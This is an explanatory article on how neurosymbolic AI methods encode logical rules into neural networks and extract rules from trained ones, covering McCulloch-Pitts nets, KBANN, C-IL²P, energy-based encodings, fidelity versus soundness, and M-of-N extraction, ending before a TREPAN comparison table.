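# Translating between logical rules and neural networks: methods, exact correspondences and losses

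## What does it mean for a network and a set of rules to say the same thing?

A logical rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, then this conclusion holds". A neural network is a large collection of simple numerical units, joined by weighted connections, that turns an input into an output using only arithmetic. A bank could decide loan applications with written rules or with a network trained on past decisions, and the decisions might agree for every applicant. People can read rules, dispute them and compare them with the law, while networks learn from examples and can handle photographs and speech, for which nobody knows how to write adequate rules. Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines the two, have therefore spent decades working on ways to translate between them.

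There are three ways to translate between rules and a network. A designer can set the network's weights by hand so that it computes what the rules prescribe. A designer can also add the rules to the training loss, the error score that training is meant to lower, so that every violation raises the score. Or an analyst can read rules out of a finished network. The first two are usually called encoding, and the third is called rule extraction. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, point to a trade-off between the two kinds of encoding. Hand-set weights come with a proof that the network contains the rules, but later training on data can erase the rules. Rules in the loss are part of the training itself, but the network often satisfies them only approximately, especially where the data contradict them.

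The idea of translation is as old as the artificial neural network. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) let the firing of a nerve cell stand for a proposition that is either true or false, since a cell either fires or does not. They proved that the behaviour of any net without loops can be described by a formula built from "or", "and", "and not" and time delays, and that for any such formula there is a net that behaves as it prescribes. One of their examples was the illusion that a cold object feels warm when it touches the skin for a moment. They wrote the conditions for feeling heat and cold as formulas about a heat receptor and a cold receptor, then assembled a net from the formulas piece by piece. A formula that is true when all its parts are false has no net, because a cell with no input does not fire.

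### Atoms, rules and models

An atom is a statement that can be true or false and can't be broken into smaller statements. Three examples are A, "there is smoke"; B, "someone pulled the handle"; and C, "the alarm sounds". The rule C ← A means "C if A". C is the rule's head and A is its body. A body can also join several atoms with "and". A rule with an empty body is a fact, so writing A on its own asserts that there is smoke. A knowledge base is a set of statements that someone takes to be true, such as {C ← A, C ← B, A}.

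An interpretation gives every atom a truth value, so three atoms allow eight interpretations. A model of a knowledge base is an interpretation that makes all its statements true. (This sense of "model" is unrelated to a trained network.) A knowledge base entails a statement if the statement is true in all its models. In ordinary logic, the alarm base has two models, because smoke and alarm must be true but the handle can be true or false. Logic programming, the tradition behind most early encodings, is stricter: an atom is true only if some rule derives it. The models are then the interpretations that stay unchanged after applying all the rules once. Logicians write this step as a function called the immediate consequence operator, T_P. No rule concludes B, the handle atom, so B is false and the program has one model, with A and C true.

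Many-valued logics allow truth values between 0 and 1, so "It is hot" may be true to degree 0.7. The connectives become functions on numbers. Negation is usually 1 − x, and there are several candidates for "and", including the minimum, the product, and max(0, x + y − 1), which comes from Łukasiewicz logic. For the values 0.6 and 0.7, these give 0.6, 0.42 and 0.3. All three match ordinary "and" when the inputs are 0 or 1. A degree of truth differs from a probability, which measures uncertainty about a statement that is either true or false.

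### Neurons, weights and training

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. Its output is g(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The oldest choice for g is the step function, which gives 1 if the total is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, so the neuron outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches the threshold −b. With two inputs of weight 1, a bias of −1 makes the neuron compute "or", and a bias of −2 makes it compute "and".

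Most networks get their weights from gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. This doesn't work with step functions because they are flat everywhere except at the jump, so a tiny change in a weight almost never changes the output. Trainable networks instead use functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, or the ReLU, max(0, x), which is zero for negative totals and rises in a straight line for positive ones. This makes translation harder, because a step neuron's output of 1 can be read directly as "true", whereas a sigmoid's output of 0.73 needs either a cut-off or a logic with truth values between true and false.

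### When a network encodes a knowledge base

Researchers had defined the encoding of a knowledge base in a network in several ways. Some required the network to settle into the knowledge base's models. Others required those models to be the lowest points of an energy function, a quantity that falls as the network runs, and others required a training loss to reach zero. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) proposed one definition to cover them all.

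An encoding function maps each state of the network (the list of all its neurons' values) to the interpretations that fit it. In the simplest version, each visible neuron stands for one atom, with 1 meaning true and 0 false, and hidden neurons have no assigned meaning. The network then runs, with each state producing the next, and an aggregation function, usually union or intersection, combines the sets of interpretations for the states it settles into. The result is a single set, M_N. The network is a neural model of a knowledge base L if M_N is not empty and contains only models of L. It is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, a statement follows from L exactly when it is true in every interpretation in M_N. Proofs usually establish the simpler and stronger condition that M_N equals the set of all models of L.

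Their first example encodes {C ← A, C ← B, A}. The network has a neuron for each atom and one hidden neuron, h. Connections of weight 1 run from A to h, from B to h and from h to C. The bias of A is +1, the other three biases are −1, and every neuron uses the step function. All four neurons update simultaneously, each from the previous values of the others. Suppose the network starts with B and C on and A and h off.

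| | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After update 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After update 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No connection leads into A or B, so their biases alone switch A on and B off. In the first update h still receives the old value of B, for a total of 1 − 1 = 0, and switches on. C receives the old value of h, for a total of 0 − 1 = −1, and switches off. In the second update A keeps h on and h switches C on, after which nothing changes.

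The network reaches (1, 0, 1, 1) from all sixteen possible starting states in at most three updates, so this is its only stable state. Leaving out h, the state maps to the interpretation in which A and C are true and B is false. This is the program's only model, so the network is a semantic encoding of the program. Because h delays the signal by one update, every two updates also change A, B and C exactly as one round of applying the rules would.

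The result depends on which logic is used. In ordinary logic, the same three statements have a second model, in which B is also true. The network then counts only as a neural model, because "B is false" holds in its one stable state but the statements do not entail it.

A network may never settle into one state. Odense and d'Avila Garcez also describe a pair of neurons, each with a bias of 2, a connection of weight −1 to itself and one of weight −1.5 to the other. From any starting state, the pair ends up alternating forever between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The union of the two corresponding sets of interpretations is the set of models of "A if and only if B", while their intersection is empty. Intersection suits networks in which each state fixes the truth values of only some atoms, so that one has to combine the states to get a full interpretation.

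The weak point of the framework is the encoding function. For any network with one stable state and any knowledge base, one can define a function that sends that state to the base's models. The network then counts as encoding the base, whatever its weights are. d'Avila Garcez and Odense compare this with the philosopher John Searle's remark that the wall behind him implements the word processor Wordstar, provided one may choose freely which state of the wall counts as which state of the program. Requiring one neuron per atom prevents this, but it also excludes knowledge bases about infinitely many objects, because they have infinitely many atoms and no network has that many neurons. Looser maps, which represent an atom by a pattern across several neurons, avoid this limit. There is not yet a general test of which maps are legitimate.

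To cover networks that follow rules only partly, the framework adds a score between 0 and 1, which equals 1 exactly when the network is a neural model. Suppose three output neurons give 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, read as independent probabilities that three atoms are true. If the knowledge base requires the first two atoms to be true and the third to be false, the score is 0.4 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.192. Odense and d'Avila Garcez call this score a fidelity measure, though "fidelity" has a narrower meaning in rule extraction.

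### Fidelity, soundness and completeness

In rule extraction, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted rules give the same answer as the network. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, measured it on test examples and distinguished it from accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. On the task of recognising stretches of DNA called promoters, their extracted decision trees were correct on 87.6% of the test examples but agreed with the network on only 85.7%.

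Unlike fidelity, which is an average over the inputs tested, soundness and completeness concern every possible input. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, define both properties for networks that take in a dataset of facts and predict further facts. A rule set is sound for a network if, on every dataset, the network predicts every fact that the rules derive. It is complete if, on every dataset, the rules derive every fact that the network predicts. A rule set with both properties is equivalent to the network.

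A single neuron is enough to show how far these notions can differ. The neuron has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, with weights of 1, a bias of −2 and the step function. Its output y is 1 when at least two inputs are 1, which happens in four of the eight possible input combinations. The table compares the neuron with four rule sets. In the table, y counts as 0 wherever no rule applies, and 101 means a = 1, b = 0, c = 1.

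| Rules | Rules give 1, network 0 | Rules give 0, network 1 | Sound | Complete | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y ← a and b | none | 101, 011 | yes | no | 75% |
| y ← a; y ← b | 100, 010 | none | no | yes | 75% |
| y ← a | 100 | 011 | no | no | 75% |
| y ← a and b; y ← a and c; y ← b and c | none | none | yes | yes | 100% |

Three of the rule sets have the same fidelity but make different errors. Fidelity also depends on the choice of inputs. If 100 and 011 together make up one case in a thousand, the rule y ← a has 99.9% fidelity. If neither appears in the test set, the rule's fidelity is 100%, even though it is still neither sound nor complete.

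Real networks can have a similar gap despite good test scores. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) trained networks to fill in missing facts in databases. The networks often reached high or near-perfect accuracy, yet the researchers verified that no rule in Datalog, a widely used rule language, was sound for them.

Saying that the network raises an alert whenever a patient has certain readings requires a sound rule. If the claim is that the network raises an alert only for the listed reasons, the rule set must be complete. High fidelity guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, but it is a reason to expect that the rules will mostly agree with the network on inputs that resemble the test examples, which is often all that people want from a summary.

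One can check a rule on eight inputs by trying them all, but a ReLU network with real-valued inputs has infinitely many. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proved that deciding whether a rule holds for such a network on every input is co-NP-complete. Given suitable evidence, one can quickly confirm that a rule fails, but no known method decides every case quickly. The proof turns a logical puzzle into a network whose output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution, so checking the rule "the output always stays below 1" amounts to solving the puzzle. Wurm also warns that papers often use "fidelity" and "completeness" to mean agreement with the training data, from which one can infer little about the network itself.

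### Same outputs, different insides

Even an equivalent rule set describes only what a network outputs. The neuron in the example adds up three numbers, and nothing in it corresponds to "a and b". A different network could have three hidden neurons, one for each rule in the table's last row, and an output neuron that fires when any of them does. The two networks agree on all eight inputs, so the same three rules are sound and complete for both. Cutting one connection in the larger network removes the rule y ← a and b and keeps the other two, but no change to any one weight or to the bias of the single neuron does the same.

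McCulloch and Pitts noted that each of their formulas corresponds to an indefinite number of differently wired nets. They also knew that real nerve cells change with use. They replaced these cells with fictitious nets of unchanging cells that behave the same way, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

Rules that match a network's behaviour are enough to replace it or to certify that it will never produce a certain output. Explaining how the network reaches its answer, or editing one rule by editing the weights, requires a match between the rules and the network's internal computation, which is much harder to establish. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an experiment with a small network trained on XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Within a size limit, 56 different Boolean formulas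 compute XOR. A search of the network's activations for places where each step of a formula might be happening found 159 perfect matches for just two of these formulas, with some for each. A perfect fit between a formula and a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that formula rather than another.

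## How are simple rules written into a network's weights?

Propositional rules, which contain no variables, are the easiest to encode. "If there is smoke, the alarm sounds" is propositional, whereas "If there is smoke in a room, the alarm in that room sounds" uses a variable to cover every room. A propositional program has only finitely many atoms, so a network can have a unit (neuron) for each one, and a designer can work out the weights by hand.

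The network has to compute the immediate consequence operator, T_P, which applies all the rules of a program P once. It makes an atom true exactly when some rule with that atom as its head has a body that is true in the current interpretation. All other atoms become false, including any that were true before. Writing ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", consider this program:

- A
- C ← A ∧ ¬B
- C ← ¬A ∧ B

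A is a fact, and C is true when exactly one of A and B is true. If all three atoms start out false, the first application of T_P makes A true, the second makes C true, and the third changes nothing. T_P leaves the program's models unchanged, so they are called fixed points of T_P.

### One hidden unit per rule

In 1994 Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke showed how to build a network that computes T_P for any propositional program. Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda give a revised version in *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*. All units use the step function, and the recipe is as follows:

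1. Give every atom an input unit and an output unit, each with threshold 0.5.
2. Add one hidden unit for every rule. Connect the atoms in the rule's body to it, with weight 1 for a plain atom and −1 for a negated one.
3. Set the hidden unit's threshold to l − 0.5, where l is the number of plain atoms in the body.
4. Connect the hidden unit to the output unit of the rule's head with weight 1.
5. Connect every output unit back to the input unit of the same atom with weight 1.

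For C ← A ∧ ¬B the threshold is 0.5. The hidden unit's weighted sum is 1 when A is on and B is off, and 0 or less otherwise, so the unit switches on only when the body is true. A fact has an empty body, so its hidden unit has threshold −0.5 and is always on. An output unit switches on when at least one of its hidden units is on. The hidden units therefore compute "and" and the output units compute "or". One pass through the network is one application of T_P and takes two steps, regardless of the number of rules.

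The feedback connections make the network apply T_P repeatedly. The network stops changing when it reaches a fixed point, but it does not reach one for every program. With the single rule A ← ¬A, the unit for A switches on and off forever. The program {A ← ¬B, B ← ¬A} has two fixed points, one with only A true and one with only B true. But a network that starts with both atoms false turns both on, then both off again, and so on, so it never reaches either fixed point.

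Hitzler and colleagues prove that the network reaches the same fixed point from every starting state if there is a way to measure distances between interpretations under which T_P shrinks every distance by at least some constant factor. The converse also holds. A simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary, is whether the program is acyclic, meaning that its atoms can be numbered so that the head of each rule has a higher number than every atom in its body. The lowest atoms then get their final values in the first round, the next ones in the second, and so on. Programs without negation may contain cycles, but if all atoms start out false, they can only switch on, so the network always settles.

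The network needs n rounds to settle when n rules form a chain, each using the conclusion of the one before. This is no faster than an ordinary computer working through the rules in order. Results in complexity theory make it unlikely that any parallel machine can process long chains much faster in general. If every rule depends only on facts, however, the network finishes in five steps, whatever its size.

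### Why the hidden layer is necessary

The hidden layer is necessary even when the rules contain no negation. Hitzler and colleagues show this with the program {A ← B, A ← C ∧ D, A ← E ∧ F}, which a simpler network with inputs connected directly to outputs can't compute. The textbook example of a function that such a network can't compute is "exactly one of A and B", but writing that as rules takes negation.

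Suppose that a single unit computed A directly, with threshold θ and weights c, d, e and f for C, D, E and F. The unit must switch on when only C and D are on, so c + d ≥ θ, and when only E and F are on, so e + f ≥ θ. It must stay off when only C and E are on, or only D and F, because no rule applies, so c + e < θ and d + f < θ. Adding the first two conditions gives c + d + e + f ≥ 2θ, but adding the last two gives c + d + e + f < 2θ, so no weights satisfy all four.

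The published proof instead averages the weights of interchangeable inputs until all are equal. One of its steps fails because it treats B as interchangeable with the other inputs, although B alone is enough to derive A and C alone is not. The result still holds because the four inequalities don't use the rule A ← B. A single unit only adds up its inputs, so it can't represent which conditions belong to the same rule.

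### KBANN: rules that can be trained

Gradient descent can't train step functions, so it can't correct wrong rules in a network built this way. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) replaced the step function with the sigmoid. Their system, KBANN, starts from roughly correct rules and uses examples to correct them. They credited the translation of rules into threshold units to McCulloch and Pitts and to Stephen Kleene, and presented training such networks as their own contribution.

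KBANN takes acyclic rules. If a conclusion has several rules, the system first gives each rule with more than one condition its own intermediate unit, for the same reason that the earlier construction needs a hidden layer. It then sets the weights:

- A plain condition gets weight ω and a negated one gets −ω.
- A unit for "and" gets threshold (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of plain conditions.
- A unit for "or" gets threshold ω/2.

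Towell and Shavlik used ω = 4, which worked well in their experiments. Finally, KBANN adds inputs that an expert considers relevant but the rules omit, adds links of weight zero until neighbouring layers are fully connected, and adds a tiny random number to every weight. With the extra links, training can add conditions that the rules left out.

For the rule A ← B ∧ C ∧ ¬D, the weights are 4, 4 and −4 and the threshold is (2 − ½) × 4 = 6. (d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe KBANN as limited to rules without negation, but the negative weight is in the original paper.)

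| B | C | D | Weighted sum − threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0.002 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the unit gives the right answer in all these cases. But when another rule uses the conclusion, the next unit receives 0.88 when it should receive 1. The following table shows what happens when every fact is true and every rule should fire. Each rule has one condition in the middle column and two in the right-hand column, where both conditions are conclusions from the level below.

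| Level | One condition per rule | Two conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

With one condition per rule, the output falls towards 0.5 but never crosses it, but with two conditions it is below 0.5 by the third level. The network can also treat a false conclusion as true. If five rules for the same conclusion each fail by a single condition, their units each output 0.12. The "or" unit above them then receives 5 × 4 × 0.12 ≈ 2.4, which exceeds its threshold of 2, so it outputs 0.59.

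Larger weights would solve this, since with ω = 10 the two-condition chain stays above 0.99 at every level. But the sigmoid is nearly flat at such values. Its slope at the output of a rule that fires is about sixteen times smaller than with ω = 4, so gradient descent can barely change the rules. Even with ω = 4, the network starts out confident whether or not its answers are right, so training corrects its mistakes more slowly. Towell and Shavlik therefore trained it with cross-entropy, an error score that penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the usual squared error.

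### C-IL²P: how large the weights must be

*The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (Garcez and Zaverucha, 1999), usually shortened to C-IL²P, addresses the problem of accumulating errors. Its network has the same layout as Hölldobler and Kalinke's, with one hidden unit per rule and feedback from outputs to inputs. The units use a sigmoid that ranges from −1 to 1, f(x) = 2/(1 + e^(−βx)) − 1, where β sets the steepness. The designer chooses a number A_min between 0 and 1. An output of at least A_min counts as true and an output of at most −A_min counts as false, so the weights must keep every unit's output out of the range between these two values.

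França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez (2013) restate the formulas in *Fast Relational Learning using Bottom Clause Propositionalization with Artificial Neural Networks*. All weights are W or −W. Let k be the number of conditions in a rule, μ the number of rules with the same head, and m the largest k or μ in the program. Then

W ≥ (2/β) · [ln(1 + A_min) − ln(1 − A_min)] / [m(A_min − 1) + A_min + 1].

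The threshold is (1 + A_min)(k − 1)W/2 for a hidden unit and (1 + A_min)(1 − μ)W/2 for an output unit. The denominator must be positive, which requires A_min > (m − 1)/(m + 1), so programs with long rules need an A_min close to 1.

The bound comes from the worst cases. For A ← B ∧ C ∧ ¬D, with β = 1, A_min = 0.8 and m = 3, the formula gives W ≈ 3.66 and a threshold of about 6.59. When the body is true, the total is lowest if all three conditions hold at only 0.8. It is then 3 × 0.8 × 3.66 − 6.59 ≈ 2.2, and f(2.2) is 0.8. When the body is false, the total is highest if two conditions hold at 1 and the third fails at −0.8. It is then (1 + 1 − 0.8) × 3.66 − 6.59 ≈ −2.2, and the output is −0.8. Inputs that are just strong enough therefore produce an output just strong enough for the next unit, so the signal can pass through any number of rules without fading.

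The bound also explains the collapse in the last table. For rules with two conditions, W must be at least 3.1 even with the best choice of A_min. KBANN's activations run from 0 to 1, so the equivalent weight there is about 6.2, well above the 4 that KBANN uses.

With such weights the network follows T_P, and it settles if the program is of a suitable kind, such as acyclic. In *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty*, Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017) build the network for the rules A ← B ∧ C ∧ ¬D and A ← E ∧ F and the fact B. From any starting state, it ends with B on and everything else off. They also use the method for legal and social norms with exceptions. If α creates an obligation β unless γ holds, they rewrite the norm as β ← α ∧ ¬γ before encoding it.

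The guarantee covers the network only before training. França and colleagues found that the initial weights could be so large that the slope of the activation function was almost zero and training failed. Their successor system, CILP++, therefore scales down the weights and thresholds before training. This puts W below the bound and moves the outputs closer to zero, so the guarantee no longer applies. To keep the inserted rules from fading during training, CILP++ also uses those rules as training examples.

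### Rules as the low points of an energy function

In the constructions so far, signals run from a rule's body to its head. Gadi Pinkas instead based his approach on Hopfield networks, in which the connection between two units has the same weight in both directions and the units update one at a time. Each state has an energy, which is a sum of terms for single units and for pairs of connected units, and no update raises it. Pinkas designed his networks so that a state's energy is the number of rules broken in that state.

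The alarm program {C ← A, C ← B, A} from the previous section shows how. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression A(1 − C) equals 1 when A is true and C is false, which is the only way to break the first rule, and 0 otherwise. Doing the same for the other two statements and adding up gives

E = A(1 − C) + B(1 − C) + (1 − A) = 1 + B − AC − BC.

Each product in the result becomes a connection. The connections between A and C and between B and C each have weight 1, and B has a bias of −1. The energy is 0 when A and C are true, whether or not B is, and at least 1 in every other state. The two lowest-energy states are the program's two models in ordinary logic, whereas the T_P network has only one stable state.

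Because the connections work in both directions, the network can also be used to reason backwards. In a network for the single rule C ← A, if C is held false, the energy is lowest when A is false too. The statements can also have different weights, called penalties. In this system, known as penalty logic, the preferred interpretations are those with the smallest total penalty, so it still gives answers when the statements contradict each other. D'Avila Garcez and Odense note that every penalty-logic knowledge base corresponds exactly to a Hopfield energy function, and vice versa.

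However, a network can stop before it reaches a model. In the alarm example, the state with all atoms false has energy 1, since it violates the statement A. Changing any one atom leaves the energy the same or raises it, so a search that accepts only improvements stops there.

Boltzmann machines reduce this problem by updating at random, in a way that favours low energy but sometimes allows it to rise. Logical Boltzmann machines, which Son Tran and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced, give such a machine one hidden unit for each way in which a formula can be true. The designer first rewrites the formula as an "or" of conjunctions, no two of which can be true together. For C ← A these are A ∧ C and ¬A. The energy is

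E = −h₁(A + C − 1.5) − h₂(0.5 − A),

where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden units, each 0 or 1. If the rule holds, exactly one hidden unit can lower the energy, to −0.5. If A is true and C is false, neither can, and the lowest energy is 0. The weights and thresholds of these hidden units are the same as in Hölldobler and Kalinke's recipe. The rewriting is the costly part, because the number of conjunctions can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

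### KBANN's tests on DNA

The best-known evidence that inserted rules help learning comes from KBANN's tests in molecular biology around 1990. The first task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes. The 106 examples were each 57 letters long, and half were promoters. The 14 rules came from the biological literature and were so strict that, used alone, they rejected all 106 sequences.

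Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier (1990) reported the first results in *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. They trained on 105 sequences, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for every sequence. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (1990), KBANN made 4 errors, an ordinary network with one hidden layer made 8, and ID3, a program that builds decision trees, made 19. In a later, separate experiment on the same data, França and colleagues measured C-IL²P's accuracy at 92.48%, which corresponds to about 8 errors.

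A difference of four sequences is small. Towell and Shavlik repeated the test with eleven orderings of the examples and ten sets of initial weights, training 11,660 networks in all, and KBANN was still significantly better than the ordinary network. Its advantage in error rate was greatest with few training examples, at about 20 percentage points, and fell to about 4 points with 80 examples. KBANN needed roughly 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

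The second task was to find splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA while making a protein. There were 3,190 examples and 23 rules, and the rules alone classified 61% of the examples correctly. KBANN again learned faster from small samples. But with the largest training set, its error rate was about two percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. Towell and Shavlik suggested that the rules either were too sparse to help much or kept the network from finding a better solution of its own.

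They also tested where the benefit came from. Networks with KBANN's connections but random starting weights did worse than KBANN and no better than ordinary networks. Ordinary networks connected mainly to the inputs that the rules mention captured only part of the gain. The full benefit therefore depended on both KBANN's connections and its starting weights.

In a further test, they deliberately damaged the promoter rules. KBANN still outperformed the ordinary network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two real ones, or when they deleted up to a tenth of the rules. It did worse than the ordinary network once they had reversed about 30% of the conditions, turning "A" into "not A" or the reverse. They advised including any rule that might be useful, but added that "it is better to say nothing than something that is absolutely false".

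Both tasks come from one field, and both rule sets were too strict, which is the kind of error KBANN repairs best. Towell and Shavlik noted this and said they had not known it when they chose the rules. They also listed as a limitation that the trained network is hard to interpret. Training can change what a unit represents, and extracting revised rules from the network requires a separate algorithm.

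### Where the method stands in 2025–2026

Setting weights by hand was long the most common way to combine logic with neural networks, but d'Avila Garcez and Odense wrote in November 2025 that the field had moved towards putting rules in the training loss. The splice-junction result suggests one reason, which is that inserted rules help most when data are scarce and can become a handicap when data are plentiful.

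Designers still build some knowledge into networks, but through the network's structure rather than particular weights. d'Avila Garcez and Odense give the example of a classifier that picks the category with the highest score. With any weights, it satisfies the rule that every input belongs to exactly one category, so training cannot undo that.

Theorists still build networks from formulas to prove what networks can compute. *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (2023) generalises the early constructions to programs in which a Boolean formula gives each variable's next value. For a broad class of activation functions, such a program has an equivalent network whose number of units grows at most in proportion to the program's size. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) gives a similar construction for many-valued logics. One example is a formula that means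 roughly "if one third, then half of p". Its truth value is min(1, 2/3 + p/2), and the construction turns it into a neuron that computes this function exactly.

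## How are rules read out of an ordinary trained network?

A designer who writes rules into a network knows what each unit stands for, but nobody knows this after ordinary training. Rule extraction methods deal with this in two ways. Decompositional methods turn each hidden and output unit into rules, then chain these rules together. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record its outputs and fit a readable model to these input-output pairs.

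### Searching for sets of links

The simplest decompositional method treats every unit as a step unit with inputs of 0 or 1. It looks for sets of inputs that switch the unit on regardless of the values of the other inputs. Saito and Nakano published a version in 1988, and Fu published another in 1991. Towell and Shavlik (1993) call it the subset method in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*.

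Suppose that unit A has incoming links from B, C, D and E with weights 2, 2, 2 and −2, and switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 3. No single condition is enough. B and C together give 4, but E might take 2 away again. Some sets of three conditions do suffice:

- A ← B ∧ C ∧ ¬E
- A ← B ∧ D ∧ ¬E
- A ← C ∧ D ∧ ¬E
- A ← B ∧ C ∧ D

In each case the sum is at least 4, whatever the remaining input is. The search also finds the rule with all four conditions but discards it because the shorter rules already cover it. The four rules are sound and complete for this unit, which switches on for five of the sixteen input combinations.

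The search can take too much computation, because a unit with n links has 2ⁿ sets of links and each extra link doubles the number to search. For a unit connected to all 228 inputs of KBANN's promoter network, the number of sets has 69 digits. The resulting list of rules can also be far too long to read. For example, describing a unit that needs any 10 of 20 equally weighted inputs takes 184,756 rules.

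Practical versions therefore limit the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik instead limited the number of sets their version could find for each unit.

### The M-of-N method

The four rules for A can be combined into one: A if 3 of {B, C, D, not E}. A link of weight −2 from E has the same effect as a link of weight 2 from "not E" with the threshold raised by 2. The unit can therefore be treated as having four links of weight 2 and a threshold of 5, so it switches on when at least three of the four conditions hold.

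Towell and Shavlik built their own method around such M-of-N rules. The form includes ordinary "and" (N of N) and ordinary "or" (1 of N). Trained weights are rarely equal, so the method first makes them equal:

1. Group each unit's links by weight, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that cannot affect whether the unit switches on, and groups that no training example needs.
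4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, using a steeper sigmoid that is closer to a step.
5. Write each unit as one rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. Replace the weights and threshold with plain M-of-N conditions, unless this would take more than five rules.

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example with seven links and a threshold of 10.9. After averaging, the links from A, C and F have weight 6.1 and the other four have weight 1.1. One heavy link and all the light ones add up to 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two heavy links alone give 12.2. The light links therefore never affect the outcome, and the rule is "2 of {A, C, F}". Grouping also shortens the search from 128 cases to 20, because only the number of active links in each group matters.

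Step 3 gives up exactness, however. A group that no training example needs may still matter for other inputs.

### Units that are neither on nor off

Both methods assume that every unit is nearly on or nearly off. When units take intermediate values, a rule can give "off" for a unit that is on, or "on" for one that is off. Suppose that in the first example B is 1, C and D are 0.45 and E is 0. With a cut-off at 0.5, only two of the four conditions hold, so the rule gives "off" for A. But the weighted sum is 3.8, so the unit switches on. If B and C are 0.7 and D and E are 0, three conditions hold and the rule gives "on", but the sum is 2.8 and the unit stays off. In a network with several layers, such errors can add up.

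The methods also assume that training has not changed what the units mean, because they name the extracted rules after the rules that KBANN inserted. Towell and Shavlik found that both assumptions usually held in KBANN's networks, but warned that randomly configured networks violate them. In an ordinary network, a concept is often spread over many units. Thrun points out in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* that a single hidden unit then typically has no clear logical meaning.

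### The 1993 experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on KBANN networks for two DNA tasks, promoters and splice junctions. The subset method extracted 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. The M-of-N rule sets were smaller than the handwritten ones KBANN started from. The table shows how often the rules and the network gave the same answer on the training examples.

| | Subset rules | M-of-N rules |
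|---|---|---|
| Promoters, all examples | 87% | 99% |
| Promoters, where the network was wrong | 24% | 10% |
| Splice junctions, all examples | 86% | 93% |
| Splice junctions, where the network was wrong | 38% | 31% |

On new examples, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks, while the subset rules were significantly worse. For splice junctions, the M-of-N rules were slightly more accurate than the networks. Towell and Shavlik attributed this to extraction removing weak links that had only fitted chance patterns in the training data. Consistent with this, the rules' earlier advantage on the promoter task disappeared once they trained the networks with a method that reduced this overfitting.

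The rules were much worse at reproducing the networks' mistakes. The M-of-N rules for promoters had 99% fidelity overall but repeated only a tenth of the network's errors, so they did little to explain why the network went wrong.

The extracted rules showed that, in recognizing promoters, the network had learned to ignore a whole group of inserted rules about the shape of the DNA and to accept imperfect matches where the original rules required perfect ones. Towell and Shavlik admitted that the extracted rules were "somewhat murky", though far easier to read than a network of 3,000 links. They also noted that DNA problems may suit the method unusually well, because a promoter can work when enough of its possible chemical bonds form, which is an M-of-N condition.

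### Querying the network

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's program for extracting decision trees from networks, needs no assumptions about the network's units. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of questions, where each answer leads to another question or to a final class. Programs that learn trees from data run short of examples deeper in the tree, because each question splits the remaining examples into smaller groups. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating random inputs that fit the answers given so far and using the network to classify them. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question, and the questions can have M-of-N form.

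TREPAN extends the tree where this promises the largest gain in fidelity. Each possible place gets the score

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone. A place that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. One that only 10% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.05 and comes first. Growth stops when almost all inputs at each remaining place belong to one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

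The table compares TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learned trees directly from the data. Size is the average number of questions in the tree.

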